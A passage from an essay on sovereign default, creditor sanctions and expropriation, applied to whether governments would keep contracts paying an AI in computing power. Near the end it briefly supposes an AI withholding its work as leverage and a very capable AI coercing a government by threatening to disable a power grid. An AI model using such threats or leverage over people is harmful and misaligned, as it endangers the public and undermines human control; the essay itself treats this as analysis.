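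Borensztein and Panizza concluded that the economic costs of default are significant but short-lived. They found that the political consequences are worse, especially for incumbent governments and their finance ministers. This may explain some repayment that the country's own interest does not, because the minister who decides whether to default is one of the people who would suffer for it. The threat of political consequences would protect an AI less, because voters punish a government when their savings disappear, but few of them would lose anything if it stopped supplying an AI with computing power.

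Hébert and Schreger (2017), in *The Costs of Sovereign Default*, used court rulings to separate the effects of a default from those of the economic trouble around it. After Argentina defaulted in 2001, most of its bondholders accepted new bonds worth much less. NML Capital, an investment fund, refused and sued in New York for the full amount. The judges barred Argentina from paying the other bondholders unless it paid NML too. Each ruling in NML's favour made Argentina more likely to default on everyone, and the rulings did not depend on how the Argentine economy was doing at the time.

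If share prices fell on those days, the prospect of default was probably the cause. Hébert and Schreger found that a 10-percentage-point rise in the probability of default reduced the value of Argentine shares by 6% and the exchange rate by 1%. In an earlier draft (2015), they estimated that an entirely unexpected default would cost between 5.9% and 10.9% of the present value of the country's output growth.

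This is much better evidence that default causes losses than a comparison between countries, though it comes from one country and measures what investors expected rather than what happened to output. A default that a foreign court brings about by blocking payments may also do more harm than one that a government negotiates quietly. Argentina was ready to pay the bondholders who had accepted its terms but unwilling to pay NML, so it defaulted in 2014 despite a cost that investors could see in the share prices.

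Other governments may have learned from the case. Niermann (2025), in *Can bond vigilantes be reassured by a higher economic cost of default?*, studied how 23 American rulings on Argentina's debts affected the bonds of Brazil, Peru, Chile, Costa Rica and Panama, which had borrowed under the same law. When a ruling made default costlier and raised the share of their money that investors expected to recover by 1%, investors' estimate of the probability of default within a year fell by 0.46%. The borrowers' economies had not changed, so investors must have thought that a costlier default would make these governments more willing to pay. Bond prices show only what investors believed the governments would do.

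A sovereign default can hurt an economy through its banks and the companies that borrow abroad. A government that took back machines it had promised to an AI would disrupt neither, and in an electricity shortage it might even raise output. The prospect of wider economic losses would protect the AI only if investors took the breach as a warning about their own contracts, as in Cole and Kehoe's model.

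### Defaults that lenders excuse

Penalties for an ordinary default may also be small because lenders never expected full payment in every circumstance. Grossman and Van Huyck model this in *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim* (1988). The contract states a fixed sum, but both sides understand that the government will pay less if disaster strikes, and the lender charges extra interest in ordinary years to make up for it. A default in a disaster is "excusable" and does not harm the government's reputation, but a default without such a reason does, and lenders stop lending.

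In this model, a loan also serves as insurance for the government. Suppose a government owes 21 next year if the year is good but only 10 if an earthquake destroys the harvest. If it pays 10 after an earthquake, the lenders lose money but have no reason to think worse of it. If it pays 10 without an earthquake, they learn that it will cheat them. So the same loss to lenders can bring the government no penalty or a severe one, depending on the circumstances.

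Hardship is difficult to tell apart from bad faith. In an earlier version of their paper, Cruces and Trebesch predicted each country's haircut from its economic conditions and treated the rest of the actual haircut as inexcusable. But that remainder may reflect hardship that their data missed as well as bad faith.

Tomz (2007), in *Reputation and International Cooperation*, studied what investors thought, using the financial press and the records of bondholders going back to the eighteenth century. He argues that they sorted governments into three types. "Stalwarts" pay in good times and bad, "fair-weathers" pay only in good times, and "lemons" may default even when times are good. Investors learned most from behaviour that surprised them. They learned little from a default in a deep slump, because both fair-weathers and lemons would default then, but they could identify a lemon when it defaulted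 in a boom and a stalwart when it paid in a slump.

During the Depression of the 1930s, most Latin American governments stopped paying their foreign debts. Argentina's national government kept paying, and Tomz describes how its standing among investors rose as a result. This is some of the best evidence that lenders try to judge a government's willingness to pay separately from its ability. But the evidence comes from letters and newspaper columns, which record only what investors said, and investors may attribute to a government's character decisions they would have made based on price.

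In *Do Countries Default in "Bad Times"?*, Tomz and Wright (2007) found only a weak connection between low output and the start of defaults from 1820 to 2004. In about 38% of cases, output was above its long-run trend when the government stopped paying, and many other governments kept paying through severe slumps. The connection would be much stronger if lenders excused hardship and punished all other defaults, because governments would then default almost entirely in bad times.

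Some of the 38% may have had good excuses that do not appear in output, such as a shortage of foreign currency after interest rates abroad jumped, or debts inherited from a regime the government had just overthrown. Others probably could have paid. A lender cannot tell from output alone whether a government is unable or unwilling to pay, and a government that has decided not to pay has an incentive to exaggerate its troubles.

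### The prediction for an AI

None of these economists studied promises to AI systems, so what follows is an extrapolation from bondholders. In the computing example, the government wanted its machines back because of a war, an electricity shortage or a new administration. On Tomz's account, a new administration that simply preferred to use the machines for something else would look like a lemon, and other AIs and perhaps other creditors would trust it less. But most people would excuse a government that took the machines to run its air defences.

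Reputation would therefore protect the AI reasonably well against a change of mind and poorly against an emergency. The AI would be most exposed when losing the machines hurt it most. A foreign bank is usually outside the crisis that stops a government from paying it and can use its other income until payments resume, but an AI that needs computing power in the same country would be affected by the crisis itself. Suppose the government withholds half of the deliveries during a two-year war, so that the AI loses 100 units of computing power. If the war has tripled the price, replacing them would cost as much as 300 units did in peacetime, and there may be none for sale.

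The AI would also have trouble showing that a government's excuse was false. Lenders can compare a finance minister's excuse with export prices and tax receipts. But the government may be the only one that knows how many machines its armed forces need, and it can declare the emergency itself, keep the figures secret and decide when the emergency is over. If it were slow to end the emergency, other creditors might not blame it, since most of them would also have wanted the machines used for the war.

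## Sanctions, gunboats and court judgments

Bulow and Rogoff proved that reputation alone cannot support lending, so they looked to foreign trade to explain why lenders ever get their money back. A country that has defaulted still has to sell its exports, and unpaid lenders can make that expensive.

### What a threat is worth to a lender

In *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, Bulow and Rogoff describe a country that exports goods and owes money to foreign banks. If it stops paying without an agreement, the banks can ask courts abroad to seize its cargoes and deposits. Other banks may stop supplying trade credit, the short-term loans that cover a shipment until the buyer pays. The country can still trade, but only by roundabout and costly routes.

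Suppose the country sells copper worth 100 a year, and trading while in default would cost it a tenth of that. It can refuse to pay and still keep 90, so it will never agree to pay more than 10 a year. The banks have no reason to take less, because the country will accept an offer that leaves it with even slightly more than 90. At an interest rate of 5%, 10 a year forever is worth 200 today, so banks that understand this will lend no more than 200.

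If the price of copper then halves, defaulting costs the country only 5 a year, and its debt of 200 is worth 100. The banks could forgive 50 of the 200 and lose nothing, but the country would gain nothing either, because it would still pay 5 a year. In July 1987, buyers were offering 97 cents per dollar of Turkey's debt and 11 cents per dollar of Peru's.

A stronger threat helps lenders only up to a point. Suppose that trading in default would cost the country 80 of its 100. The government would now rather leave the copper in port and keep bargaining, and the banks receive nothing while it does. The side that can better afford to wait gets the larger share. If stored copper loses value at a yearly rate s, the government discounts the future at a rate g and the banks at a rate b, the banks' share is

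(s + g) / (2s + g + b).

With s at 5%, g at 10% and b at 5%, the banks get 60 and the country keeps 40. Raising the threat from 80 to 95 would not change this split. If higher interest rates elsewhere raised b to 8%, the banks' share would fall to about 54, because they would be in more of a hurry to lend the money to someone else. The country also never pays more than it gains by exporting, since it could use its goods at home.

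The threat to seize cargoes works only if the banks would profit from carrying it out. If seizures always cost them more than they brought in, the government would know the banks were bluffing and would pay nothing.

In this model, the two sides reach a deal at once because both can see where the bargaining will end. The country cannot promise not to reopen the deal next year, so they bargain constantly, but the banks never disrupt any trade. The theory is hard to test because sanctions would be rare whether the threat worked well or lenders had no power to impose them.

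Bulow and Rogoff therefore ask whether the threat is large enough to explain the payments that governments make. Peruvian officials put the cost of trading around sanctions at 10–15% of the value of trade. In 1984, a disruption costing Argentina, Brazil and Mexico 9% of the value of their combined imports and exports would have been more expensive than paying 5% of their combined foreign debt every year. Mexico's finance minister, Jesús Silva Herzog, said that his country imported 30% of its food and could not just tell its creditors to "Go to Hell". This is some evidence for the theory, although a minister who has decided to pay has good reason to tell voters that he had no choice.

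### When creditors sent warships

Creditors had harsher ways to enforce debts before the First World War. Mitchener and Weidenmier (2005), in *Supersanctions and Sovereign Debt Repayment*, call it a "supersanction" when foreign powers responded to a default by applying military pressure or taking control of the debtor's finances. They count 43 defaults by 25 countries between 1870 and 1913. Twelve led to supersanctions, and in six others private creditors took assets such as railways or public land.

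Venezuela is the best-known case. It stopped paying its debts during a revolution that also destroyed much foreign property. When President Cipriano Castro ignored the resulting claims, Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded two of his ports in late 1902 and seized the customs houses, and Germany shelled a fort. Castro agreed to arbitration in February 1903. A year later, a tribunal at The Hague rewarded the use of force by ruling that the three blockading powers should be paid before other creditor countries, including the United States, which had sent no ships.

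In other cases the creditors stayed for decades. Britain took over Egypt's finances after occupying the country in 1882. About ten years later, Egypt's debt had fallen from ten to five times its tax revenue, and it could borrow at roughly half its old interest rate. Representatives of European bondholders collected revenues in the Ottoman Empire from 1881, and the European powers imposed a similar arrangement on Greece in 1898.

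Bond prices suggest that investors approved of supersanctions. The sanctioned countries' spreads over British government bonds fell by about 8 percentage points after supersanctions began. The fall was still substantial when Mitchener and Weidenmier allowed for the general decline in spreads by comparing these countries with Chile, which always paid. For the five countries that issued new bonds in London or Paris both before and after supersanctions began, the implied probability of a complete default fell by 63% on average. The supersanctioned countries were in default almost 47% of the time beforehand and almost none of the time afterwards.

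Even announcing a threat could move bond prices. In 1904 Theodore Roosevelt declared that the United States would intervene in neighbouring countries that did not pay their obligations. *Empire, Public Goods, and the Roosevelt Corollary* (Mitchener and Weidenmier, 2004) found that the prices of those countries' bonds rose by 74% on average over the following year.

It is less clear that fear made governments more willing to pay. In Egypt, Greece and the Ottoman Empire, foreigners collected the taxes and paid the bondholders, so the local government's willingness hardly mattered. Those were also the only three supersanctioned countries that went on to borrow large sums. The creditor powers usually intervened where they had strategic interests, and Mitchener and Weidenmier acknowledge that nobody can know whether these countries would have reformed without intervention. The risk of intervention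 also did not prevent the 43 defaults. Tomz, whose work on investors' opinions supports the reputation theory, disputes that gunboats were a common way of collecting debts. He argues that creditor governments sent them mainly over other grievances, such as injuries to their citizens and damage to those citizens' property. Venezuela had given them cause to complain about both unpaid debts and these other grievances.

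The blockade led Argentina's foreign minister, Luis María Drago, to propose that no state should collect a public debt by force. The Hague peace conference of 1907 adopted a weaker rule. Governments that signed its convention agreed not to use armed force to recover contract debts owed to their citizens, unless the debtor refused arbitration or ignored the award. The United States kept intervening in Central America and the Caribbean for another two decades. Today customary international law forbids using military force to collect a sovereign debt, according to the law professors Weidemaier and Gulati in *Sovereign Debt and the “Contracts Matter” Hypothesis*.

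### Whether trade falls after a default

Without warships, creditors would have to punish a defaulting government through trade, as Bulow and Rogoff supposed. Rose (2002), in *One Reason Countries Pay their Debts*, looked for this effect in fifty years of trade among more than 200 trading partners. He used a gravity model, which predicts how much two countries trade mainly from their size and the distance between them. After a government renegotiated its debts with the Paris Club, a group of creditor governments, its trade with those creditors was lower than the model predicted. The decline was about 8% a year and lasted around fifteen years.

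Creditors could have caused that decline by punishing the debtor, but a country in crisis may also buy less from everyone. *Trade Dynamics in Sovereign Debt Crises*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, notes that both output and domestic demand fall significantly when countries default or restructure. To tell the explanations apart, Martinez and Sandleris (2011), in *Is it punishment?*, tested whether a defaulter's trade fell more with its creditors than with other countries, as it should if creditors were imposing sanctions. They found that it did not.

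The older evidence also counts against routine trade sanctions. Mitchener and Weidenmier found no general fall in trade after defaults between 1870 and 1913, and defaulters' trade with Britain, the main creditor, was if anything higher than expected. In the 1860s Barings, then the largest provider of trade credit, asked the British government to make Guatemala pay its debts. It would hardly have needed to ask if it could have forced payment by withholding credit. Trade did fall under supersanctions, by about 30% in Venezuela during the blockade.

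Together these studies make it unlikely that creditors regularly punish defaulters by cutting off trade. They do not refute the recontracting model, in which the two sides settle before any trade is lost. A better test would be whether governments pay more when creditors gain a new way to hurt them. Changes in sovereign immunity law since the 1970s provide something close to such a test.

### Winning in court and failing to collect

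Until the middle of the twentieth century, British and American courts generally refused to hear claims against foreign governments. Western governments came to think this unfair to private companies that competed with state-owned ones, including Soviet trading firms that nobody could sue. The United States passed the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act in 1976, and Britain passed a similar law two years later. Both allow lawsuits over a foreign state's commercial activities. In 1992 the US Supreme Court ruled in a case against Argentina that issuing bonds is a commercial activity.

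Schumacher, Trebesch and Enderlein (2018), in *Sovereign defaults in court*, used more than 10,000 pages of court records to identify 158 disputes between foreign commercial creditors and 34 defaulting governments from 1976 to 2010. Creditors filed 130 of these in the United States. Fewer than 10% of debt crises in the 1980s and early 1990s involved a lawsuit, but about half did in later years. Most of the new plaintiffs were hedge funds that bought defaulted debt cheaply and sued for the full amount. New York had a rule against buying debt in order to sue on it, but hedge funds lobbied to change it, and it was effectively gone by 2004.

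A fund that sues over a defaulted bond usually wins, but collecting is much harder because most of a government's property is inside its own borders, where a foreign judge has no power. Property abroad is protected too. Under American law, a creditor can normally seize a foreign state's assets only if the state uses them for commercial activity in the United States, and only if that same activity gave rise to the claim. A bondholder therefore normally can't seize an embassy, because it isn't used commercially, or a cargo of wheat, because it has no connection to the bond. Creditors have tried to seize presidential aircraft, an Argentine navy ship and some Argentine dinosaur fossils on exhibition in Europe, and most of these attempts failed. Of the 158 disputes, 85 ended in a private settlement, and Schumacher and colleagues could identify only 10 in which the creditor collected on a court's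 judgment.

Creditors can benefit from trying to seize assets even when they fail, because a ship's captain or an oil buyer may not want to wait for the judge's decision. In the Republic of Congo, creditors holding less than $500 million of debt disrupted the country's oil exports for years. A government may pay to get rid of such creditors, as Bulow and Rogoff predicted.

The fund that sued Argentina, NML Capital, belonged to Elliott Management, which had already found a better method than chasing assets. Many government bonds contain a *pari passu* ("on equal footing") clause. Lawyers disagree about what the clause means for a government, since a government can't be liquidated. Elliott argued that it barred Peru from paying creditors who had accepted a restructuring unless Peru also paid those who had refused. In 2000 Elliott used this argument to block a Peruvian interest payment on its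 way through Euroclear, a European settlement system. Rather than default on its restructured bonds, Peru quickly paid Elliott about $58 million.

NML used the same clause against Argentina. A New York judge could not take money from the Argentine treasury by force, but he could forbid Bank of New York Mellon, the trustee that handled Argentina's payments, to pass any money on. His order of February 2012 covered everyone who helped to prepare or process a payment. Argentina appealed, but in June 2014 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and the second default followed in July. Argentina's president, Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, refused to pay the funds she called vultures. Mauricio Macri's new government settled in 2016, paying the holdout creditors more than $10 billion.

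The Argentine case supports Bulow and Rogoff in one respect. The holdouts got much more than other bondholders because they had a stronger threat. But the threat was also carried out and did damage for almost two years, which should not happen if both sides can foresee the outcome. Argentina and the funds may have disagreed about how long each could hold out, or Fernández de Kirchner may have valued defiance for its own sake.

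Schumacher and colleagues found that governments' foreign borrowing dropped close to zero in years when creditors were suing them and trying to seize assets. Between 2000 and 2010, no government facing such a lawsuit in London or New York issued a bond there, since a creditor might have seized the proceeds. Companies in the same countries went on borrowing abroad, so the drop was probably due more to the lawsuits than to the countries' general troubles.

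Cruces and Trebesch found that governments that imposed larger haircuts waited longer to borrow again. But Schumacher, Trebesch and Enderlein (2015) found in *What Explains Sovereign Debt Litigation?* that creditors are also more likely to sue after larger haircuts. Some of the wait may therefore be due to lawsuits rather than a damaged reputation with lenders.

Creditors can sue and collect through foreign courts only while the governments that host those courts allow it. In 2010 Britain barred such lawsuits against poor countries that were receiving debt relief, and after 2003 the UN Security Council shielded Iraq's assets from its creditors.

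### Why governments sign strict contracts

Lenders and governments pay expensive lawyers to negotiate long contracts, which is odd if courts can seldom collect. Weidemaier and Gulati think economists have given these contracts too little attention. Before the American and British immunity laws, almost no government bond contained a waiver of immunity from lawsuits. Soon afterwards, virtually every bond sold to foreign investors had one, except those of the safest borrowers, such as the United States and Germany. Governments were giving up a privilege they valued, presumably because investors wanted the waiver in return for lending.

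Weidemaier and Gulati give two reasons why the terms matter. First, a contract can widen what a creditor is able to disrupt. If a government waives its immunity from seizure, American law no longer requires a connection between the asset and the debt, so the holder of an unpaid bond can go after the cargo of wheat. Second, even without courts, breaking the terms can damage a government's reputation for keeping its promises, which can be separate from its reputation for managing its economy. A government that devalues its currency may look incompetent without looking dishonest, and it can still borrow by promising to repay in dollars. Breaking the terms of a contract puts that option at risk too.

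The choice of law matters for the same reason. In 2012 Greece passed a law that let a two-thirds vote of bondholders impose losses on the rest, and applied it to bonds it had already issued under Greek law. It could not do this to bonds under English law. Greece continued to pay most holders of its foreign-law bonds in full.

This is strong evidence that a government finds it easier to break a promise when it controls the law governing that promise. It is weaker evidence that foreign law would protect every creditor, because foreign-law bonds were less than a tenth of Greece's debt and the government could afford to spare them. Investors seem to value the protection mainly in bad times. In the euro area, foreign-law bonds had little or no price advantage in calm periods but a significant one in crises. Weidemaier and Gulati concede that contracts may play only a modest role overall. Lawyers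 also sometimes copy clauses out of habit. The *pari passu* clause, for example, was in many contracts long before anyone agreed on what it did.

### An AI that can only stop working

An AI has no navy, and under present law it has no standing to sue. Its only remaining sanction is to withhold its work. None of these economists and lawyers considered an AI as a creditor, so the following applies their reasoning to a new case.

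In the computing example, if a rival AI could replace the first one for 10 units a year, the reputation theory predicts that the government would take back the machines. In the recontracting model, the government would instead offer the first AI about 10 units a year, and the AI could not do better by refusing. The remaining deliveries are worth 1,038 units today, so the offer would be a haircut of roughly 81%.

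Even that may be too hopeful, because the AI has to be willing to carry out its threat. A bank can sell a cargo it seizes, but an AI that stops working gets nothing to sell and gives up whatever the government would pay for new work. The government could refuse to honour the old contract but offer to pay in advance for the next discovery, and an AI that cared only about its future income would accept. Its threat would be believable only if it had other customers, or if its developer had trained it never to work for a government that owed it anything. The government might respond by having it retrained.

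During the American Civil War, arms suppliers stopped giving the Confederate government trade credit because it had not paid them (Weidenmier 2004, *Gunboats, Reputation, and Sovereign Repayment*). The government gave them bonds backed by cotton, and it was still making payments on them in March 1865, a few weeks before its capital fell. The suppliers had what an AI would need, a product the government wanted urgently and could not easily get elsewhere. But the bonds amounted to less than 2% of Confederate spending, and Weidenmier concludes that sanctions of this kind can support only a small amount of lending. An AI in the suppliers' position might recover a few months of missed deliveries, but it could hardly rely on the same threat to protect fifteen years of them.

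The AI would also be in a weak bargaining position if it expected its developer to replace it soon. In the recontracting model, an impatient creditor gets a smaller share, and a government could wait.

A very capable AI might have a means of coercion closer to a gunboat, such as the ability to disable a power grid. Using it would cause the conflict that Salib and Goldstein hope contracts will prevent. It would also give the government a strong reason to switch the AI off.

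The AI would be in a stronger position if people with legal rights held its claim. A human trustee could sign the contract, sue on it, and even sell the claim to a fund like NML, though only at a discount. The most useful lesson from Argentina is that a court can constrain an intermediary when it cannot constrain the state. Suppose the government rents its machines from a cloud company with offices in New York, and under the contract the AI's deliveries rank equally with the government's other uses. A New York judge might forbid the company to run the government's other work until the AI received its share. If the machines stood in a government data centre in the government's own territory, there would be no intermediary for the judge to order. Payments on foreign bonds usually have to pass through banks abroad, but a government can often supply computing power without anyone outside the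 country.

The contract would also have to be governed by foreign law, with disputes heard in foreign courts. The governments with the most computing power may be the least likely to agree to this, since the United States borrows under its own law and does not submit to other countries' courts. An AI that made a contract with the United States would be in a position like that of a Greek investor holding bonds under Greek law.

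Another state might press the AI's claim instead. Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded Venezuela on behalf of their citizens when it suited them, and took the first share of the money. Creditors' own governments have also abandoned them. In the 1980s Allied Bank won a lawsuit against Costa Rica, but the US government pressed it to accept the same terms as the banks that had not sued. A foreign government would be a more reliable protector if it had its own stake in the deliveries, such as a right to a quarter of the computing power, because it would then lose something whenever the AI did.

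## Expropriation after the investor has committed its money

Lenders can refuse a government its next loan, and a few have blocked its payments abroad. A company that has built a mine in a foreign country has already spent its money and cannot move the mine. The company's position is closer than a lender's to that of an AI that has handed over a treatment and is waiting for the computing power it was promised.

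### The obsolescing bargain

Suppose a mine costs 100 to build and earns 30 a year for ten years, after running costs. Before construction, the company can still invest elsewhere. Ignoring interest, the state can therefore ask for at most 20 a year, which leaves the company 10 a year, just enough to recover its 100. Once the mine is open, the company will keep working it for any income above zero, because closing it would not bring the 100 back. The state can then raise its demand to 29 a year, and the company will still do better by staying.

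The economist Raymond Vernon named this problem the obsolescing bargain in 1971. In Eden, Lenway and Schuler's summary (*From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, 2004), the first agreement favours the company, and power then shifts to the state as the company's assets become "hostages".

A company that expects this will not build the mine, and the state loses the 200 it could have collected. The state might restrain itself if it wanted another mine. Raising its demand from 20 to 30 at the start would gain it 100 over ten years, but it would lose 200 if a second company then cancelled a mine that would have paid it that much. With no second mine in prospect, nothing restrains the state. Thomas and Worrall make the same point about any deal with a known final period in their 1990 draft on expropriation. The state would certainly seize the investment in that period, so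 the company would not invest in it. The period before then becomes the last one, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so the company never invests.

When dealings have no known end, the threat to stay away works better for a mining company than for a bank. Bulow and Rogoff showed that a defaulting government can replace loans with savings, but savings are no substitute for engineers and technology that only the company has. The threat weakens once local workers know how to run the project, because it can then continue without the investor, as Tomz and Wright (2008) point out in *Sovereign Theft*. If the project needs parts or managers from the company every year, seizing it destroys much of its value.

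### Why the company should start small

Thomas and Worrall (1994), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, studied what agreement between a company and a state could last without a court to enforce it. In their model, the company decides every year how much to invest, and the state can seize that year's output. If it does, the company never invests again. Under the contract that is best for the company, investment starts low and grows, and the state receives nothing until investment is close to its final level. The state's expected future income therefore rises over time, while the company's falls.

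A simplified version without uncertainty shows why. Suppose that investing 100 in a year produces 200, and that investing more would cost more than it brought in. Smaller investments yield more for each unit spent, so 64 produces 160. Both sides value a payment next year at 0.8 of the same payment today, a number economists call the discount factor. The company could offer this contract:

| Year | Company invests | Output | State receives | Company's profit |
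|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 102 | 0 | 76 |
| 2 | 41 | 128 | 0 | 87 |
| 3 | 64 | 160 | 0 | 96 |
| 4 onwards | 100 | 200 | 40 | 60 |

In the third year, the state could seize 160 of output. If it waits, it will receive 40 a year from the fourth year on. That income will be worth 200 when it begins and is worth 160 in the third year, so the state has just enough reason to wait. In the first year, the same income is three years away and worth only 102, so the company can risk only 102 of output. If the company had invested 100 in the first year and offered the state nothing until the fourth, the state would have seized the resulting 200 of output.

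Starting small reduces early output, but the contract is still worth 361 to the company at the start, compared with 300 if it invested 100 and paid the state 40 every year from the beginning. By the fourth year, the company's remaining profits are worth 300. Its position still worsens, as Vernon predicted, but on a schedule both sides can foresee.

In this example, investment can reach 100 only if the state cares enough about the future. Its discount factor must be at least 0.5, because below that, even receiving the entire profit every year would be worth no more to the state than one seizure.

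Some projects can start small, unlike a mine that has to be built all at once. Thomas and Worrall cite evidence that chemical companies invested in stages, though this was somewhat less efficient, so that they would have something new to offer when governments pressed them. Imperial Oil cancelled a Canadian tar sands project in 1981 and later resumed the work in six stages. An executive explained that the company wanted to make sure the incentives were still there.

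### How often states expropriate

The political scientist Stephen Kobrin counts expropriations in "acts". An act is a government forcing foreign owners to give up any number of firms in one industry in one year, so taking twenty banks in a year counts the same as taking one. Tomz and Wright use a wider definition of expropriation that includes nationalisation, sales under threat, taking control without claiming ownership, and forcing investors to accept substantial changes to a contract. All of these count even if the government offers compensation.

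Kobrin found that governments in 76 poorer countries forced out the owners of at least 1,535 firms between 1960 and 1976. Those firms made up only 4.4% of the value of foreign-owned firms in the countries concerned, but the losses were unevenly spread. Thomas and Worrall cite another estimate, for 1956 to 1972, that nearly 20% of assets were taken without compensation, most of them in Cuba. Kobrin counted 598 acts of expropriation between 1960 and 1985, and 28 governments committed 374 of them.

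Hajzler's *Expropriation of Foreign Direct Investments* extends the earlier list of expropriation acts to cover 1993 to 2006, and shows fewer cases than in the 1970s but a rise after the mid-1990s. His *Resource-based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies* (2011) shows that mining, farming and other primary industries account for around 40% of expropriation acts but only about 22% of output in developing countries.

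In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) found that governments were more likely to nationalise oil companies between 1960 and 2006 when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. According to their VoxEU summary, the pattern also holds within a single country over time, so it does not merely reflect differences between countries such as Norway and Venezuela. Many contracts give the state a fixed royalty on sales, so a rise in price mostly benefits the company and increases what the state would gain by taking over.

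Researchers agree less about the role of politics. Minor, who extended Kobrin's list to 1992, repeated an earlier study and doubted that political instability leads to expropriation. He thought economic performance was a better explanation. The tests in *Expropriation of foreign direct investments*, a *Public Choice* article, suggest that governments expropriate more out of political self-interest than for the national good. If so, a government may break a contract that benefits the country when doing so would help the people in office.

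Investors respond to the risk of expropriation. According to *Expropriation Risk and FDI in Developing Countries* (2017), a one-standard-deviation fall in that risk is associated with 72% more foreign direct investment. Even so, some governments attract new investors after repeated seizures. Bolivia took over Standard Oil's business in 1937, then granted concessions to Gulf Oil in the 1960s and seized them in 1969. It later invited foreign companies back and began expropriating them again in 2006.

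Hajzler explains these cycles by the price that such governments charge for mineral rights. If the mining company expects to lose its mine after four years, it can still break even by keeping 25 a year and paying the state 5. The state collects 20 over those four years and 180 over the remaining six, for the same total of 200 that an honest state would have received. The company has priced the seizure into the deal, much as lenders charge interest to cover defaults. In practice, a seized mine often earns less, so the country may end up worse off.

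### Whether expropriation and default come together

If breaking one promise ruined a government's reputation with everyone, as in Cole and Kehoe's model, the government would do best to break all its promises at once. Tomz and Wright tested this on defaults and expropriations from 1929 to 2004 and found that the two were most common at different times, defaults in the 1930s and 1980s and expropriations in the 1970s.

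Countries that default on their debt also tend to expropriate investors at some point. Nearly 70% of countries either did both or did neither, and a relationship this strong would arise by chance less than 1 time in 1,000. Some governments seem less trustworthy than others, but they rarely break both kinds of promise at the same time.

One explanation is that investors mostly care about how the government treats their own group. Another is that there was more foreign-owned property to take in the 1970s and more debt to default on in the 1980s. The data fit both explanations, so they do not show whether bondholders would hold it against a government if it broke a promise to an AI.

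Default and expropriation may also happen at different times, because a lender is owed a fixed sum and a company is owed a share. Suppose a mine earns 60 in a boom and 15 in a slump, and the company is entitled to a third. Seizing the company's share would bring the government 20 in the boom but only 5 in the slump. A lender who is owed 10 in both cases is most at risk in the slump. The company is at risk both from a government so short of money in a slump that it takes the 5, and from one that waits for the boom to take the 20. These two motives, need and the larger gain, exactly cancel out if a 10% rise in income matters equally to rich and poor.

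The 1970s were boom years for many exporters of raw materials, which suggests opportunism, although the wave of expropriations began before prices soared.

### Four seizures and what the owners received

Foreign companies acquired oil rights in Mexico before the revolution of 1910, while the law still gave landowners the oil under their land. The constitution of 1917 declared that the oil belonged to the nation, but later agreements left the companies in possession of their older holdings. In 1937 oil workers went on strike, and a labour board ordered large pay rises. The companies refused to pay even after the Supreme Court upheld the order, and President Lázaro Cárdenas expropriated them in March 1938. The companies claimed hundreds of millions of dollars, partly for oil still in the ground. Mexico agreed in 1942 to pay the American companies about $24 million plus interest, and in 1947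 it agreed to pay the larger British-controlled company $81 million plus interest.

In 1967, Chile's government bought 51% of the main Chilean copper mine owned by Kennecott, an American company. Kennecott agreed to expand the mine in return for lower taxes and guarantees about how Chile would treat the investment. In July 1971, under President Salvador Allende, Congress voted unanimously to nationalise the large copper mines. Allende then deducted $774 million in "excess profits" that he said the companies had made since 1955. The deduction exceeded the value placed on the biggest mines, so on paper their former owners, Kennecott and Anaconda, owed Chile money. The military government that overthrew Allende settled in 1974 for about $68 million with Kennecott and about $250 million with Anaconda.

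Venezuela nationalised its oil in 1976. In the 1990s, when oil was cheap, it let foreign companies back in and cut royalties on many contracts to 1% of revenue. By 2007 the price of oil had more than tripled. President Hugo Chávez first raised royalties and then demanded that the state oil company own at least 60% of the big projects in the Orinoco region. Chevron, BP, Total and Statoil accepted, while ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips refused and lost their projects. An arbitration tribunal awarded ConocoPhillips more than $8 billion in 2019, but the company has had great difficulty collecting any of it. ExxonMobil won $1.6 billion in 2014, but a review panel annulled most of the award in 2017.

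Argentina privatised the oil company YPF in 1993, and YPF's statutes required anyone who took control to offer to buy out the other shareholders. By 2012 the country was importing large amounts of energy, and the government accused YPF's Spanish owner, Repsol, of investing too little. YPF had also recently announced a large shale oil discovery. Argentina took 51% of the company from Repsol through Law No. 26,741 (Efraim and Morante, 2026, *Argentina's Fiscal Relief*). Repsol asked for about $10 billion and settled in 2014 for $5 billion in government bonds.

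The government never made the offer to the other shareholders. Two of them, Petersen Energía and Petersen Energía Inversora, sued in New York, and in 2023 Judge Loretta Preska ordered Argentina to pay $16.1 billion. It was the largest judgment an American court had ever made against a foreign state, according to WilmerHale's *Second Circuit Vacates $16.1 Billion Judgment in Long‑Running Litigation Against Argentina* (2026). She also ordered Argentina to hand over its YPF shares to help pay the judgment. By early 2026 the debt had grown to more than $18 billion, and a large share of it would have gone to Burford Capital, the investment firm that had paid for the lawsuit.

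On 27 March 2026 an appeals court reversed the judgment by two votes to one (Bloomberg Law, *Argentina Gets $16 Billion US Judgment Tossed on Appeal*, 2026). It also set aside the order to hand over the shares. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, told the country that it was "a day of celebration" (Associated Press, 2026). He had nothing to do with the seizure but would have had to find the money for it. The court refused in June to rehear the case (Simson, *2nd Circ. Rejects Bid To Rehear $16B YPF Argentina Ruling*, 2026). The dispute may continue into 2027, according to bne IntelliNews' *Argentina wins reprieve in $16bn YPF case* (2026).

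Lawyers at Steptoe think the reversal shows how hard it is to pursue states in court, though they caution that the result may depend on the facts of the case. The claim also depended on Argentine law, even though a New York court heard it. Greek bondholders whose contracts were under Greek law had the same problem.

In three of the four cases, the owners eventually received something, years late and well below what they had asked for. The states paid when they wanted something new from abroad. Mexico wanted American credit, Chile's new rulers wanted foreign loans, and Argentina wanted companies to develop its shale. Venezuela, which showed the least interest in winning back its former investors, has paid the least in proportion to the awards against it. Four cases are weak evidence, but they fit Thomas and Worrall's model, in which a state treats investors well only to attract future investment.

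### Taking by taxation and pleading necessity

A state can take a mine's income without using force. If it raises its share from 20 a year to 22, then 25 and then 28, it ends up with almost all of the income, and no single step looks like a seizure. Lawyers call this creeping expropriation. Kobrin's count leaves out cases in which the company still owns the mine, so his figures understate what investors have lost.

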